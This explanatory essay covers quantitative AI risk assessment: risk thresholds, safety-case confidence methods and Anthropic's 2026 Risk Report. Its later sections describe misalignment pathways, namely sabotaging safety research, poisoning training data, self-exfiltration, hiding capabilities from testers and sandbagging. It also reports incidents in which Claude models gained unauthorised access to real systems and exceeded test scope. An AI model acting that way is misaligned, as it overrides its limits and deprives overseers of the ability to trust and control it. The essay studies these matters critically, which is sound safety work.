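A limit on expected harm would also include the amount of damage. If a serious attack cost $500 million on average, a 3.8 per cent chance would mean an expected loss of about $19 million a year. But as Kaplan and Garrick objected, such a figure does not distinguish frequent small accidents from rare large ones. According to Koessler and colleagues, regulators more commonly set a different limit for each size of accident, at least for deaths. The Dutch nuclear limit allows an accident that kills 10 people once in 100,000 years, but one that kills 1,000 people only once in a billion years, so an accident 100 times as deadly must be 10,000 times rarer.

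The limit also has to cover the same range of harms as the risk model. American rocket launches once had a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of debris, toxic gas and blast. The regulator later replaced these with a limit of 100 in a million for all three together. Likewise, a limit for phishing alone should be stricter than one for all cyberattacks. The specialists at the workshop thought that many current risk models may in effect give lower bounds, because they cover only some of the ways harm could happen. Comparing such an estimate with a limit for all cyberattacks would make an AI model look safer than it is.

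### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds let companies measure cyber and biological risks in the same units, such as deaths or dollars, and divide their safety spending accordingly. Two capability thresholds, by contrast, might allow very different amounts of risk without anyone noticing. A risk limit set in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that a large risk was acceptable.

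However, a company that can't raise the limit has a reason to lower its risk estimate, and uncertain inputs make this easy. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could check the estimates, or that companies could ask different assessors to estimate different steps of an attack, so that no assessor estimates the total risk.

The three-node network shows how a risk limit can help set a capability threshold, as Koessler and colleagues recommend. Before the test, the chance of a serious attack is 1.1 per cent if the model's capability is low and 5.2 per cent if it is high. The overall chance reaches the 3 per cent limit when the probability of high capability reaches 46 per cent, so the developer could require more safeguards then. But if defences were certain to be strong, even a highly capable model would create only a 2 per cent chance of a serious attack, and the extra safeguards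 would not be needed. A company that keeps the same capability threshold for years is therefore assuming that defences stay about the same.

Because risk estimates are still unreliable, Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing a risk threshold could require a company to run more tests, or to notify its board or a regulator, without settling the decision itself. Whoever is notified might have the power to veto the release. This approach would suit a network like the one for phishing, where a single doubtful table entry could change the result.

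### The EU Code and California's SB 53

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires developers to model and estimate each serious risk. Modelling means specifying the "pathways" by which a risk might materialise, according to the definition quoted in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers must estimate the probability and severity of every risk they identify. The Code allows estimates in words or numbers, so a developer can comply without calculating a distribution.

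Developers must also forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain the forecast's assumptions and uncertainties. The Code calls for state-of-the-art methods unless a simpler one can conclusively rule out the risk, but Jackson and colleagues note in the workshop paper that the Code does not define "state of the art". The Code also requires a safety margin without specifying its size.

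California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk and to publish their assessments and safeguards. By the workshop paper's summary, a catastrophic risk is one that could plausibly contribute to an event causing more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The definition sets the size of the harm but not its maximum acceptable probability, so two developers could comply while accepting very different risks. The law also largely lets developers choose how to estimate risk and sets no margin for error.

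### Who should choose the limit

One objection to this approach is that how much risk to accept is a political decision that can't be settled by calculation. It depends on who benefits, who is harmed and whether the people harmed agreed to the risk. Jackson and colleagues accept this and call defining intolerable risk a societal challenge, not a statistical one. They add that most people exposed to AI-enabled cyberattacks never chose the risk and have little influence over the companies and governments that control it.

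The limits in other industries support this objection. Koessler and colleagues report that the acceptable frequency of accidents that kill 1,000 people ranges from once in a million years to once in 100 billion years, depending on the industry and country. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and few have systematically weighed costs against benefits.

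The baseline for measuring risk is also a political choice. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer a limit on the *increase* in risk due to AI, but leave open whether to compare a new model with a world without AI or with one that already has today's models. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that when developers compare new models with existing ones, the total risk can rise undetected. If a rule let each new model add half a percentage point to the yearly chance of a serious attack, six releases could add three points without breaking it.

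But capability thresholds don't avoid the political decision. A company that releases a model because it scored below a threshold has also accepted some risk on the public's behalf, usually without saying how much. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set risk limits, because the public bears much of the harm. Ziosi and colleagues cite proposals to consult the public, for example through panels that represent different groups. Panel members could debate whether a 3 per cent yearly chance of a serious attack is too high, but would find it much harder to judge whether a model should be allowed to solve 55 of 80 test tasks.

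## Assigning probabilities to the claims in a safety case

So far the probabilities have described harm, such as the number of attacks or the damage they do. A developer presenting a safety case also has to consider how likely its own argument is to be wrong. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate this probability for a published argument that an AI system cannot help people carry out serious cyberattacks.

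### The cyber inability argument

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, wrote the argument as a template for developers to fill in. Its main claim is that deploying the system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. In simplified form, the claims beneath it are:

- The system would not help attackers with conventional cyberattacks, even without safeguards.
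  - The developer has identified the easiest ways to cause serious harm. One is helping a technical non-expert to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure.
  - Success at a set of hacking puzzles is a good guide to success at such attacks.
  - Even with the system's help, a non-expert does not do as well at the puzzles as a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next level of attacker, or anyone more skilled.
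  - The testers drew out the system's full ability, and the system did not deliberately underperform.
- The system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks.
  - The developer monitors for new kinds of attack, will revise the safety case if it finds one, and can quickly take the system offline.

The first branch focuses on the easiest attacks because a system that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. The second branch relies on monitoring because nobody can test a system on attacks they haven't thought of.

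Each step also needs a side-claim, which states what must be true for the step to work, such as that the list of attack scenarios is complete. Goemans and colleagues assume several side-claims without evidence. They also record eight defeaters, which are specific reasons the argument might fail. For example, evaluators under commercial pressure might choose puzzles that the system is bad at, and a company might be reluctant to shut down a product that earns money.

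The template describes the acceptable level of risk in words because Goemans and colleagues thought that connecting test results to a numerical limit would suggest more rigour than anyone could yet achieve. But they acknowledged that their claims are binary, so each is treated as certain once a developer has supported it. They suggested giving each claim a probability and carrying the probabilities up to the main claim, which Barrett and colleagues tried to do.

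### The Assurance 2.0 method

Barrett and colleagues used Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby introduced in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). It has three stages:

1. Build an argument in which each claim must be true if the claims and side-claims beneath it are true, and check that the evidence at the bottom is strong enough.
2. Search for defeaters, preferably with the help of outsiders who want to find mistakes. Refute each one, or change the argument or the system to deal with it.
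3. List the doubts that remain and decide whether the risk from them is small enough to accept.

Assessors calculate probabilities only for an argument that they already consider logically sound.

The first stage includes a useful check on evidence. Suppose a developer is 80 per cent sure, before testing, that its model lacks a dangerous ability. A model without the ability would fail the test 99 per cent of the time, but a model with the ability would also fail 60 per cent of the time because the elicitation is weak. If the model fails, the developer should become 87 per cent sure:

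(0.8 × 0.99) / (0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.87

That is less reassuring than it sounds, because the developer had most of that confidence before the test, which added only seven percentage points. Assurance 2.0 therefore compares the probability of a claim before and after the evidence, but it does not specify how large the difference must be.

### Fifty copies of a language model

Many of the claims are about what people will do, such as whether executives would take a profitable system offline. Barrett and colleagues wanted to estimate the probabilities of such claims with the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. They had no human experts, so they used 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, each with a role such as economist or policy analyst. The copies had up to five rounds to reach agreement.

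To test the panel, Barrett and colleagues gave it 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel's probabilities matched how often the events happened more closely than the site's human forecasters' probabilities did. Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel how likely each of the eight defeaters was to prove valid. It put seven between 62 and 73 per cent, and gave 19 per cent to the eighth, that a model could hide its abilities even from testers who retrained it.

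When Barrett and colleagues repeated the procedure ten times, the answers typically varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points. They counted this as an advantage over human panels, but as with SaferAI's simulated experts, consistent answers may still be wrong. The Metaculus test is limited evidence too, because its questions had definite answers by a fixed date. It is much less clear what would settle whether "evaluators may bias tasks under pressure".

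Taken at face value, the estimates would severely undermine the argument. If the eight defeaters were independent, the chance that none was valid would be about 1 in 3,700. However, Barrett and colleagues expected developers to remove or reduce most of the defeaters with further work.

### Combining confidence across claims

To see how doubts add up, Barrett and colleagues expanded one small part of the argument, the claim that a developer could detect a new type of attack and take its system offline within seven days. They made up the probabilities for illustration.

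| Sub-claim | Confidence from the evidence | Confidence in the side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every novel attack within a day | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| The developer updates the safety case within five days | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| The developer takes the system offline within a day | 80% | 70% | 56% |

A seventh probability, also 80 per cent, covers the side-claim that these steps follow one another without delay.

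*Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) proposed two rules for combining such figures. The product rule multiplies them, which assumes that the claims are independent, and gives 17 per cent here. The sum-of-doubts rule adds up the chances that each claim is false and subtracts the total from 100 per cent. In this case the doubts total 150 per cent, so the guaranteed confidence is zero.

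Like the food-safety assessors' sum of bounds, this total is an upper limit on the chance that at least one claim is false, whether or not the claims are independent. It is exact only if no two claims can be false together. Barrett and colleagues incorrectly write that it is exact if the doubts are independent.

Even when every claim is quite secure, a long argument may not be. Suppose an argument needs ten claims to be true, and an assessor is 95 per cent confident in each:

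- If the claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or 60 per cent.
- If no two can be false together, the ten 5 per cent doubts add up to 50 per cent, which leaves 50 per cent.
- If they are all true or all false together, the chance is 95 per cent.

However the claims are related, the figure must be between 50 and 95 per cent. It is near the top of that range when the claims depend on one shared assumption, but then a single mistake can defeat the whole argument.

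Barrett and colleagues found that a developer would need about 99.3 per cent confidence in each of the seven parts of the seven-day claim to reach 95 per cent confidence in the whole claim. The two rules give almost the same answer when doubts are this small. For an argument with 100 parts, the requirement rises to about 99.95 per cent, which allows an assessor to be wrong about only one such claim in 2,000. Nobody can justify that much confidence in a judgement about how executives will behave in an emergency. Even 95 per cent confidence in the whole argument may be too low for a system that could cause a catastrophe.

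The rules also penalise thoroughness. If a developer writes down an assumption that a less careful one would omit, the calculated confidence falls even though the system is no more dangerous. Bloomfield and Rushby allowed assessors to adjust the result upwards to compensate, but Barrett and colleagues point out that such adjustments are subjective and make assessments harder to compare.

### Which parts of the exercise worked

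Barrett and colleagues concluded that the overall figure for a complete cyber safety case could easily fall to zero, so a developer could not use it to judge when its work was sufficient. They found the calculation more useful for comparisons. For example, if the developer refuted the evidence that novel attacks often go unnoticed for weeks, confidence in the seven-day claim would rise from 17 to 25 per cent. Refuting the evidence that executives would ignore the shutdown procedure would raise it only to 20 per cent. Even though the probabilities are invented, a comparison like this can help a team decide what to investigate first.

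Barrett and colleagues also proposed a score for ranking defeaters that don't threaten the argument's logic. With equal weights, it adds the probability that a defeater is valid to the gain in confidence from refuting it, then divides by the effort required. Unnoticed attacks score (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6, or 1.38, and the ignored shutdown procedure scores 0.85. But because the formula adds probability and gain instead of multiplying them, a defeater that is very likely to be valid can score highly even if refuting it would achieve nothing. With a probability of 0.9, no gain and an effort of 0.6, it would score 1.5 and rank first. They do warn that the ranking depends on the weights.

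If some doubt remains about whether monitoring would catch a novel attack, Assurance 2.0 requires the developer to assess the resulting risk. That means estimating the likelihood and damage of attacks that nobody can describe yet, and monitoring was supposed to make such estimates unnecessary.

Barrett and colleagues still recommend the method, because looking for defeaters and checking the logic improve a safety case even if nobody trusts the final number. They think the most realistic aim is a detailed shared understanding between developers and regulators.

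### Confidence in the argument and the chance of catastrophe

If the calculation gives 60 per cent, that is the confidence in the safety case, and the chance of catastrophe may be much lower than 40 per cent. Barrett and colleagues compare this confidence to confidence in a weather forecaster. A forecaster whose predictions of sunshine are right 19 times out of 20 is 95 per cent reliable, but when a prediction is wrong, the result is usually some cloud or rain, and very rarely a hurricane.

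A safety case can also contain a false claim and still reach a true conclusion. For instance, the hacking puzzles might be a poor guide to real attacks, but the system might be unable to help with real attacks anyway. Even if the main claim is false, meaning the risk is above the acceptable level, a catastrophe may still be unlikely. If the developer had defined "unacceptable" as a yearly risk above some limit, the remaining 40 per cent would be an upper bound on the probability that the risk exceeds that limit, provided the argument's logic was sound and the assessor's probabilities were right.

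Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give a formula that connects confidence with risk:

*R* = *P* × *R*₁ + (1 − *P*) × *R*₂

*P* is the probability that the argument is correct, *R*₁ is the risk if it is correct, and *R*₂ is the risk if it is not. Suppose the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 if the argument is correct and 1 in 1,000 if it is wrong. With 60 per cent confidence, the overall risk is:

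0.6 × 0.00001 + 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.0004

That is about 1 in 2,500. The risk could be 40 per cent or more only if a catastrophe were almost certain whenever the argument was wrong.

The doubt still matters a great deal, because almost all of the risk in this example comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Making the system perfectly safe when the argument is correct would hardly change the total risk. Raising confidence in the argument from 60 to 95 per cent would reduce it to about 1 in 17,000. *R*₂ is also the hardest input to estimate, since it applies when the developer has misunderstood something. If it were 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 1,000, the total risk would be 4 per cent a year.

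### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

Engineers disagreed about assigning probabilities to claims long before anyone wrote a safety case for a language model. Advocates argue that numbers let people compare arguments and find the weak parts. Some use Bayesian networks, like the one for phishing, to represent how claims depend on one another. Others use Dempster-Shafer theory, which lets an assessor leave some belief uncommitted. An assessor with little evidence might assign 60 per cent to a claim being true, 10 per cent to its being false, and the other 30 per cent to neither. People who don't know how the claims are related can use simpler bounds, such as the sum of doubts.

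Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 practitioners for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024). According to Barrett and colleagues, 13 of them had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view. Some doubted that anyone could reliably reduce the evidence to a single number.

The most detailed criticism comes from two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), which they followed with a journal article in 2017, they examined 12 published methods. They changed some of the inputs in the worked examples provided by the methods' inventors and checked whether the answers still made sense. They found counterexamples for nine methods, and the other three had no worked example they could adapt.

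One counterexample involves a Bayesian network for the claim that a system is safe because its developers have eliminated every hazard on a list. The inventors were 90 per cent confident that the developers had eliminated the listed hazards and 85 per cent confident that the list was complete. The network gave 89.5 per cent confidence that the system was safe. Graydon and Holloway then changed only the confidence in the list:

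| Confidence that the hazard list is complete | Network's confidence that the system is safe |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90.0% |
| 85% | 89.5% |
| 0.1% | 86.4% |

The last result is absurd, because someone who is almost certain that the list omits hazards has little reason to think the system is safe. All three results fit a simple formula, in which *d* is the probability that the list is incomplete:

Confidence = 90% × (1 − 0.04 × *d*)

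Even a list that was certain to be incomplete would reduce confidence by only 4 per cent of its value. The software calculated this nonsensical result correctly from a table of probabilities that the network's inventors called "very arbitrary".

Dempster-Shafer methods had similar problems. In one such method, Graydon and Holloway lowered the confidence that a system met one of its four safety requirements from very high to very low. The share of belief assigned to "very high" confidence in the system's safety fell only from 98.8 to 97.3 per cent.

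They also found little evidence that any of the methods worked in practice. Only two had been tested empirically. In one test, 31 Master's students judged the same example arguments on two occasions, and their judgements differed from the method's results by about as much as they differed between occasions. In the other, 21 safety experts watched a presentation about the method and said whether they expected it to make assessments more accurate.

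A counterexample proves only that a method can fail. Graydon and Holloway accept that the method could still be better on average than unaided judgement, but they say its supporters would need controlled experiments or historical studies to show this.

### Bloomfield and Rushby's reply

Bloomfield and Rushby answer that Assurance 2.0 would never reach the absurd result, because assessors check the logic first. With only 0.1 per cent confidence that the hazard list is complete, they could not accept that side-claim, so the assessment would stop before anyone calculated a probability. Even if they continued, Bloomfield and Rushby's method multiplies by the confidence in the side-claim, which gives much more sensible results in the hazard example: 76.5 per cent for the original inputs and 0.09 per cent for the pessimistic ones.

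They no longer recommend the product and sum-of-doubts rules for general use, since both give very low figures for large arguments and largely ignore how the claims fit together. In their 2025 report, they instead choose a rule based on why an argument has several sub-claims. The table applies five of their rules to three sub-claims with confidences of 90, 85 and 80 per cent.

| Relationship between the sub-claims | Rule | Confidence in the main claim |
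|---|---|---|
| All are necessary, dependence unknown | Subtract the sum of the doubts | At least 55% |
| All are necessary and independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
| Each covers a separate, equally important part of the risk | Take the average | 85% |
| One covers everything that the others cover | Take the highest | 90% |
| Each independently removes doubts about the same claim | Multiply the doubts and subtract from 100% | 99.7% |

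For the seven-day shutdown, each step depends on the success of the one before, so they conclude that the product rule was correct after all. It gives 22 per cent without the final side-claim and 17 per cent with it.

This is an improvement, but the choice of rule matters a great deal, since the same three numbers can give anything from 55 to 99.7 per cent. A developer that wants a high figure will be tempted to describe its tests as independent. But weak elicitation could make two tests of the same model miss the same ability, even if they may look like separate lines of evidence.

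An average can also measure the wrong thing. Suppose ten attack scenarios are equally important and, for each one, an assessor is 95 per cent confident that a model can't help with it. The average is then 95 per cent, which is a reasonable estimate of the chance that the model can't help with a scenario picked at random. But an attacker will pick the scenario where the model does help, and Goemans and colleagues claim that the system would not help attackers in *any* realistic setting. The chance that this claim is true may be as low as 50 per cent.

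The reply deals well with extreme counterexamples, but less well with ordinary doubt. Assessors would reject a side-claim with a 0.1 per cent chance of being true, but they might accept or reject one with a 70 per cent chance, because Assurance 2.0 leaves the threshold to them. They therefore still make a yes-or-no judgement about which claims enter the calculation. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate their new rules with worked examples, the kind of support Graydon and Holloway considered insufficient.

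Bloomfield and Rushby are themselves cautious about these probabilities. They test an argument mainly by checking its logic and searching for defeaters, and use probability to compare arguments or to decide where more evidence is worth gathering. Barrett and colleagues say that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend probabilistic assessment mainly for less critical systems. This is awkward for AI developers, who most want a probability they can trust when a mistake could be catastrophic.

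### Using a risk model as evidence

Barrett and colleagues suggest that some of the difficulty comes from the claim itself. "The system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk" contains no probability, so a developer can express uncertainty only through its confidence in the argument. The developer could instead claim that the probability of cyber damage above a stated amount is no more than a stated percentage. It might then have more confidence in its argument, because it would no longer have to rule out harm completely.

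Such a claim needs a risk model to support it. Touzet and colleagues, who include Barrett, likewise recommend that a risk model should provide evidence for a safety case, with neither replacing the other. The risk model's output depends on assumptions that must be defended. For a model like SaferAI's, the safety case would need arguments that the scenarios cover the important attacks, that the benchmark scores reflect the system's real ability, and that the experts' estimates are reasonable.

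Suppose a rule allows at most a 10 per cent chance that yearly damage exceeds $1 billion, and a developer's risk model gives 5 per cent. After reading the safety case, an assessor is 80 per cent confident that the risk model is adequate, and thinks the chance would be 50 per cent if it were not. The overall chance is then:

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50% = 14%

The system passes if the assessor uses only the risk model's figure, but fails once the assessor includes doubt about the model. For the system to pass without a reduction in the risk itself, the developer would have to raise the assessor's confidence in the risk model from 80 to about 89 per cent.

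## Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report and probabilities given in words

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page Risk Report. It is structured as a risk model that multiplies probabilities by harms and adds the products, but most of the terms are words such as "low" and "very unlikely". The report covers biological and chemical weapons, automated research and misalignment. Misalignment roughly means that something in a model's internal processing is unethical, illegal or contrary to its developer's intentions. The report describes the models Anthropic had on 15 July. The most capable were Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2, which the company does not plan to release.

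### Three kinds of misalignment

In the misalignment section, Anthropic lists eight pathways by which a model might use its access to an organisation's systems to make a later catastrophe more likely. For example, it might do deliberately poor safety research, corrupt the training data of future models, copy itself to outside computers or undermine decisions in a major government.

Anthropic then sorts misalignment into three kinds. Known misalignment is the kind it has reason to think its models already have. Unknown misalignment is pervasive if it would appear across a broad range of inputs, and context-dependent if it appears only in conditions narrow enough for testing to miss. The risk from each kind is:

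Probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm left unmitigated

The table shows how Anthropic fills in these terms.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has observed it | "Low" (Claim 2) | "Likely" (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | "Very unlikely" (Claim 3) | No separate rating | "Somewhat likely" (Claim 6) |
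| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Included in the next column | "Low" (Claim 4) | "Likely" (Claim 5) |

Anthropic concluded from these ratings that the total risk through the eight pathways was very low. Claim 7 is that the list of eight pathways is sufficient, and Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Mowshowitz calls the formula an accounting identity, which is true by definition but useful only if someone can measure its terms. The formula still makes gaps easy to see. For instance, without a rating for the harm from pervasive misalignment, the argument depends heavily on such misalignment being very unlikely. Mowshowitz also rejects Claim 6, because a developer that failed to notice pervasive misalignment would probably also fail to limit its effects.

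A reader has to assign numbers to these words before multiplying them. For known misalignment, suppose "high" means 50 to 100 per cent, "low" harm means 1 to 10 per cent of a full catastrophe, and "likely" mitigation leaves 5 to 30 per cent of the harm. The product then ranges from 0.00025 to 0.03 of a full catastrophe, a factor of 120.

Adding probabilities given in words also causes trouble. A total cannot be smaller than any of its parts, so if the risk from engineered misalignment is "low", the overall risk cannot be "very low". Yet according to Constantin, Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". Mowshowitz noticed the conflict, which would have been obvious with numbers. Anthropic may have meant something different by "low" in Claim 8, or may have left engineered misalignment out of the overall rating, but readers can't tell which.

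Claim 3 shows a third difficulty, combining several arguments for the same conclusion. Anthropic judges severe pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" based on four arguments that each support a weaker rating. Experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment each support "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately harmful training and a review of how Anthropic trained these particular models each support "somewhat unlikely".

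Suppose someone who started at 50 per cent would move to 20 per cent after hearing either "unlikely" argument alone, and to 35 per cent after hearing either "somewhat unlikely" one alone. If the four arguments are independent, together they reduce the probability to 1.8 per cent. If they all rest on the same evidence, it falls only to about 20 per cent. The right figure is probably in between, since several of the arguments assume that a badly misaligned model would have shown signs of it.

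### The assumption behind many of the ratings

That assumption, Claim 1, is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. Anthropic has looked for severe misalignment and found none, but this is good evidence only if its models could not have hidden it.

Suppose an assessor thinks the chance of severe misalignment is 10 per cent before a search for it. If models can't hide misalignment and the search would miss it only 5 per cent of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 0.6 per cent. If models can hide it and the search would miss it 90 per cent of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 9 per cent.

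So Claim 1 affects the total far more than its place as one claim among eight suggests. Suppose the yearly risk of catastrophe is 0.0001 if the claim is true and 0.01 if it is false, and there is a 5 per cent chance that it is false. Bloomfield and Rushby's formula then gives a total risk of:

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.000595

About 84 per cent of that total comes from the possibility that the claim is false. Anthropic's "unlikely" could cover a wide range of probabilities, and the total depends strongly on which one Anthropic means.

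| Chance that Claim 1 is false | Total yearly risk | Share of the total from that possibility |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0002 | 50% |
| 5% | 0.0006 | 84% |
| 20% | 0.0021 | 96% |

Rating each term separately also hides that several would get worse together, as when one batch of bad fuel disables both of a reactor's generators. Suppose that if Claim 1 is true, there is a 1 per cent chance of pervasive misalignment, and 20 per cent of its harm would go unmitigated. If the claim is false, the figures are 10 and 80 per cent. With a 5 per cent chance that it is false, the averages are 1.45 and 23 per cent, which multiply to 0.33 per cent. Multiplying the two figures in each case before averaging gives the correct result, 0.59 per cent, which is almost twice as much.

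Anthropic lists the possibility that "models might have stronger covert capabilities than we believe" among the report's limitations. Mowshowitz says Anthropic also acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 failed. He thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now but will become less likely to be true as models improve.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic has published ratings of this kind since October 2025, when *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the models the company had deployed by that summer. Anthropic published a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and updated its assessment in April.

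| Date | Rating of the risk from misalignment |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | "Very low, but not fully negligible" |
| February 2026 | "Very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| August 2026 | "Low" |

The April rating gives the direction of the change but not its size. The risk might have risen by a tenth or tenfold, and the April rise might have been bigger than the August rise that changed the word.

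Anthropic said it raised the August rating because of increased uncertainty, citing "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations" (quoted by Constantin). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

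Anthropic found three of these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed them on 30 July. That search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The wider search is reassuring, but the August report came out before Anthropic published the result.

The report also came too early to include an analysis of a separate incident during tests by AISI. AISI had disclosed the incident ten days before the Risk Report appeared, but Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) later reported that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

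Greater uncertainty can raise a mean even when the best guess stays the same, so raising a rating because of uncertainty makes sense if the rating describes the mean. Anthropic defines risk as *expected* unmitigated harm, which is a mean, so the uncertainty should have been part of the calculation from the start. Instead, Anthropic reached "very low" from its claims and adjusted the word afterwards. The adjustment was in the right direction, but nobody can check whether one step was enough because the scale is undefined.

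Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to review the draft, with access to internal messages, documents and code, and published the review. According to Constantin, the review described the decision to raise the rating as "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. It also found one section more reassuring than the full record justified, and Anthropic accepted that criticism as fair. A 24-minute review by one of the models under assessment is weak evidence that the report was sound, but it did reveal a disagreement that the rating "low" didn't show. If each of those senior people had given a probability, Anthropic could have published the spread.

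### Eleven months without classifiers

Anthropic revised another rating because of a wrong assumption about safeguards. Its February report rated the risk from chemical and biological weapons as very low, partly on the assumption that classifiers blocked dangerous requests. But the contractor exchanges that Constantin described had no classifiers from May 2025, when Anthropic introduced them, until April 2026. The contractors help to train and test models on Anthropic's human feedback platforms. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off logging, so the exchanges did not go through the usual reviews.

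Afterwards, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to search the exchanges for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from authorised red-teaming. Staff read the other 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

This is fairly good evidence that little harm occurred. Even if the search had a 50 per cent chance of flagging each harmful conversation, it would have missed all of five independent ones only about 3 per cent of the time. But the search might miss similar conversations for the same reason, so this figure is optimistic.

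The gap matters more for estimates of mitigation efficacy. Suppose the classifiers remove 99 per cent of the risk from the traffic they screen. If 1 per cent of dangerous requests arrive where no classifier is running, the share of risk that remains is:

0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0199

That is twice what the developer thinks. If 10 per cent of dangerous requests arrive that way, the remaining risk is 11 times what the developer thinks. Testing the classifiers more thoroughly would not correct either figure, because the error is in assuming they are running.

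Anthropic now says that the risk in February was low rather than very low. It still thinks the gap very probably did not increase real-world risk, but that the discovery makes "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely. The second conclusion matters more for a risk model, because an estimate of how well safeguards work needs to include the chance that they are off somewhere, and finding one such gap should raise that chance even after the developer has closed it.

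### The part of the report with numbers

Anthropic did give numerical ranges for one threat, a well-resourced group that develops and uses a new weapon far more damaging than COVID-19. Mowshowitz reports three estimates:

- The chance that each potential attacker makes a serious attempt is 1 to 10 per cent.
- The chance that an attempt succeeds in producing such a weapon is 1 to 10 per cent.
- The chance that someone then uses the weapon, deliberately or not, is 5 to 20 per cent per decade.

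Multiplying the low ends gives 1 in 200,000 for each attacker, and multiplying the high ends gives 1 in 500. Anthropic's estimates for the whole threat run from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is what ten potential attackers would produce.

The range is wider than the inputs justify, as with other compounded bounds. If the inputs are independent and lognormally distributed, and their ranges are 90 per cent intervals, the total has a median of 1 in 1,000 per decade and a mean of about 1 in 560. Its 90 per cent interval runs only from 1 in 5,900 to 1 in 170.

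Mowshowitz objects that the inputs are too low, especially the chance that someone uses a finished weapon. He also asks how many attackers Anthropic has in mind, and whether the chance of success should depend on how much help AI gives. He can make these objections because Anthropic published the numbers. The misalignment section uses the phrase "very unlikely" instead of a number, so someone who thinks it is too optimistic can't say by how much.

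An unlikely event can still carry large expected damage. Anthropic calls the whole sequence "highly unlikely", and 1 in 50 per decade is about 0.2 per cent a year. But it also writes that a 1 per cent yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could imply hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. A 0.2 per cent yearly chance of an event ten times as damaging would imply twice as much. This is the expected damage from the threat as a whole. Anthropic separately rates the part its models add as low.

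### METR's reviews

METR has reviewed these reports since the pilot. Bowman and colleagues called the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 "very low", and METR (2025) agreed that it was "low". METR was slightly less confident because Opus 4 could in theory be doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the tests would not reveal, though METR considered this unlikely. METR may have meant that the risk was higher than Anthropic had said, or may have used the two terms interchangeably.

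METR also judged the risk from Opus 4.6 to be low, according to PulseAugur. METR's reviewers were concerned that a model might recognise when it was being tested, which would weaken the alignment assessment, and that some misaligned behaviour might have gone undetected.

A review in May 2026 was more critical. Anthropic's February report had concluded that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion, and found significant problems with the rigour of the overall argument and with how Anthropic interpreted its evidence about model use. This criticism should make readers less sure of the rating, though it does not show that the risk was higher. The rating "very low" comes with no range that could be widened to reflect the added uncertainty.

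In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the August report that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress due to automation. Anthropic intends the threshold as a warning before the danger arrives, so a model can cross it while catastrophic risk is still low.

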